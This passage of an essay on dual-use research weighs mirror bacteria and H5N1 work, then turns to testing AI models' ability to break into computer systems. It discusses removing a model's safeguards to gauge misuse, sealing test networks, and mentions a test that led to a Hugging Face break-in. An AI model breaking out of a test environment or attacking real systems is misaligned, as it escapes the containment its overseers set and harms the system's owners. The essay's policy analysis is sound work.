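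The same inequality explains why making a mirror bacterium is much harder to justify than studying bird flu. Birds carry H5N1 whatever scientists do, so *a* is well above zero. Nobody expects mirror bacteria to evolve naturally, so almost all the danger comes from somebody making them. A laboratory that made one for defence would create most of the risk it was trying to reduce, and would show others that making one was possible. Building dangerous self-copying machines to train Drexler's active shield would raise the same problem.

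This calculation leaves out the cost of the research and anything else people might learn from it. It also treats all losses alike, although a society should demand a wider margin if *L* might include its own extinction.

### Testing what an AI model can attack

AI developers face a version of this problem when they test whether a model can break into computer systems. They need to know this before they release the model, and defenders who know what attackers will soon be able to do can repair the likely targets first. But testing also gives the model a chance to attack something.

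Harmless substitutes are often good enough. Testers can build a practice network, plant weaknesses that software makers have already repaired elsewhere, and count how many the model finds. Officials can use the score to judge how worried they should be, without giving anyone a new method of attack. But as models improve, they solve the easy exercises, and testers have to use more realistic systems. A model may then find an unknown weakness in software that people use.

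Whether that discovery helps defenders depends on how quickly they can act. The maker of a popular web browser can send a fix to most users within days, so it makes sense to look for weaknesses and tell the maker first. But a hospital may have a scanner that nobody has updated for ten years, and a published attack on it would help criminals far more than patients. The dispute over code-breaking research centered on a similar difference between codes still under consideration and codes already in use.

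The closest parallel to the flu experiments is a test in which a company removes a model's safeguards, or trains it further in attacking, to learn the worst that a thief could do with it. This creates a more dangerous model than the one the company meant to release. A reasonable argument for the test is that rivals may produce an equally capable model within months, which makes *a* high. But the company can keep *r* low only if it guards the altered model closely, limits who can use it and deletes it afterwards.

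It also has to keep the test sealed, unlike the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A practice network with no route to the internet is somewhat less realistic, because the model can't use the outside tools a real attacker would have. That loss is usually worth accepting for a model that has just learned to attack on its own, and testers can copy many of those tools into the network beforehand.
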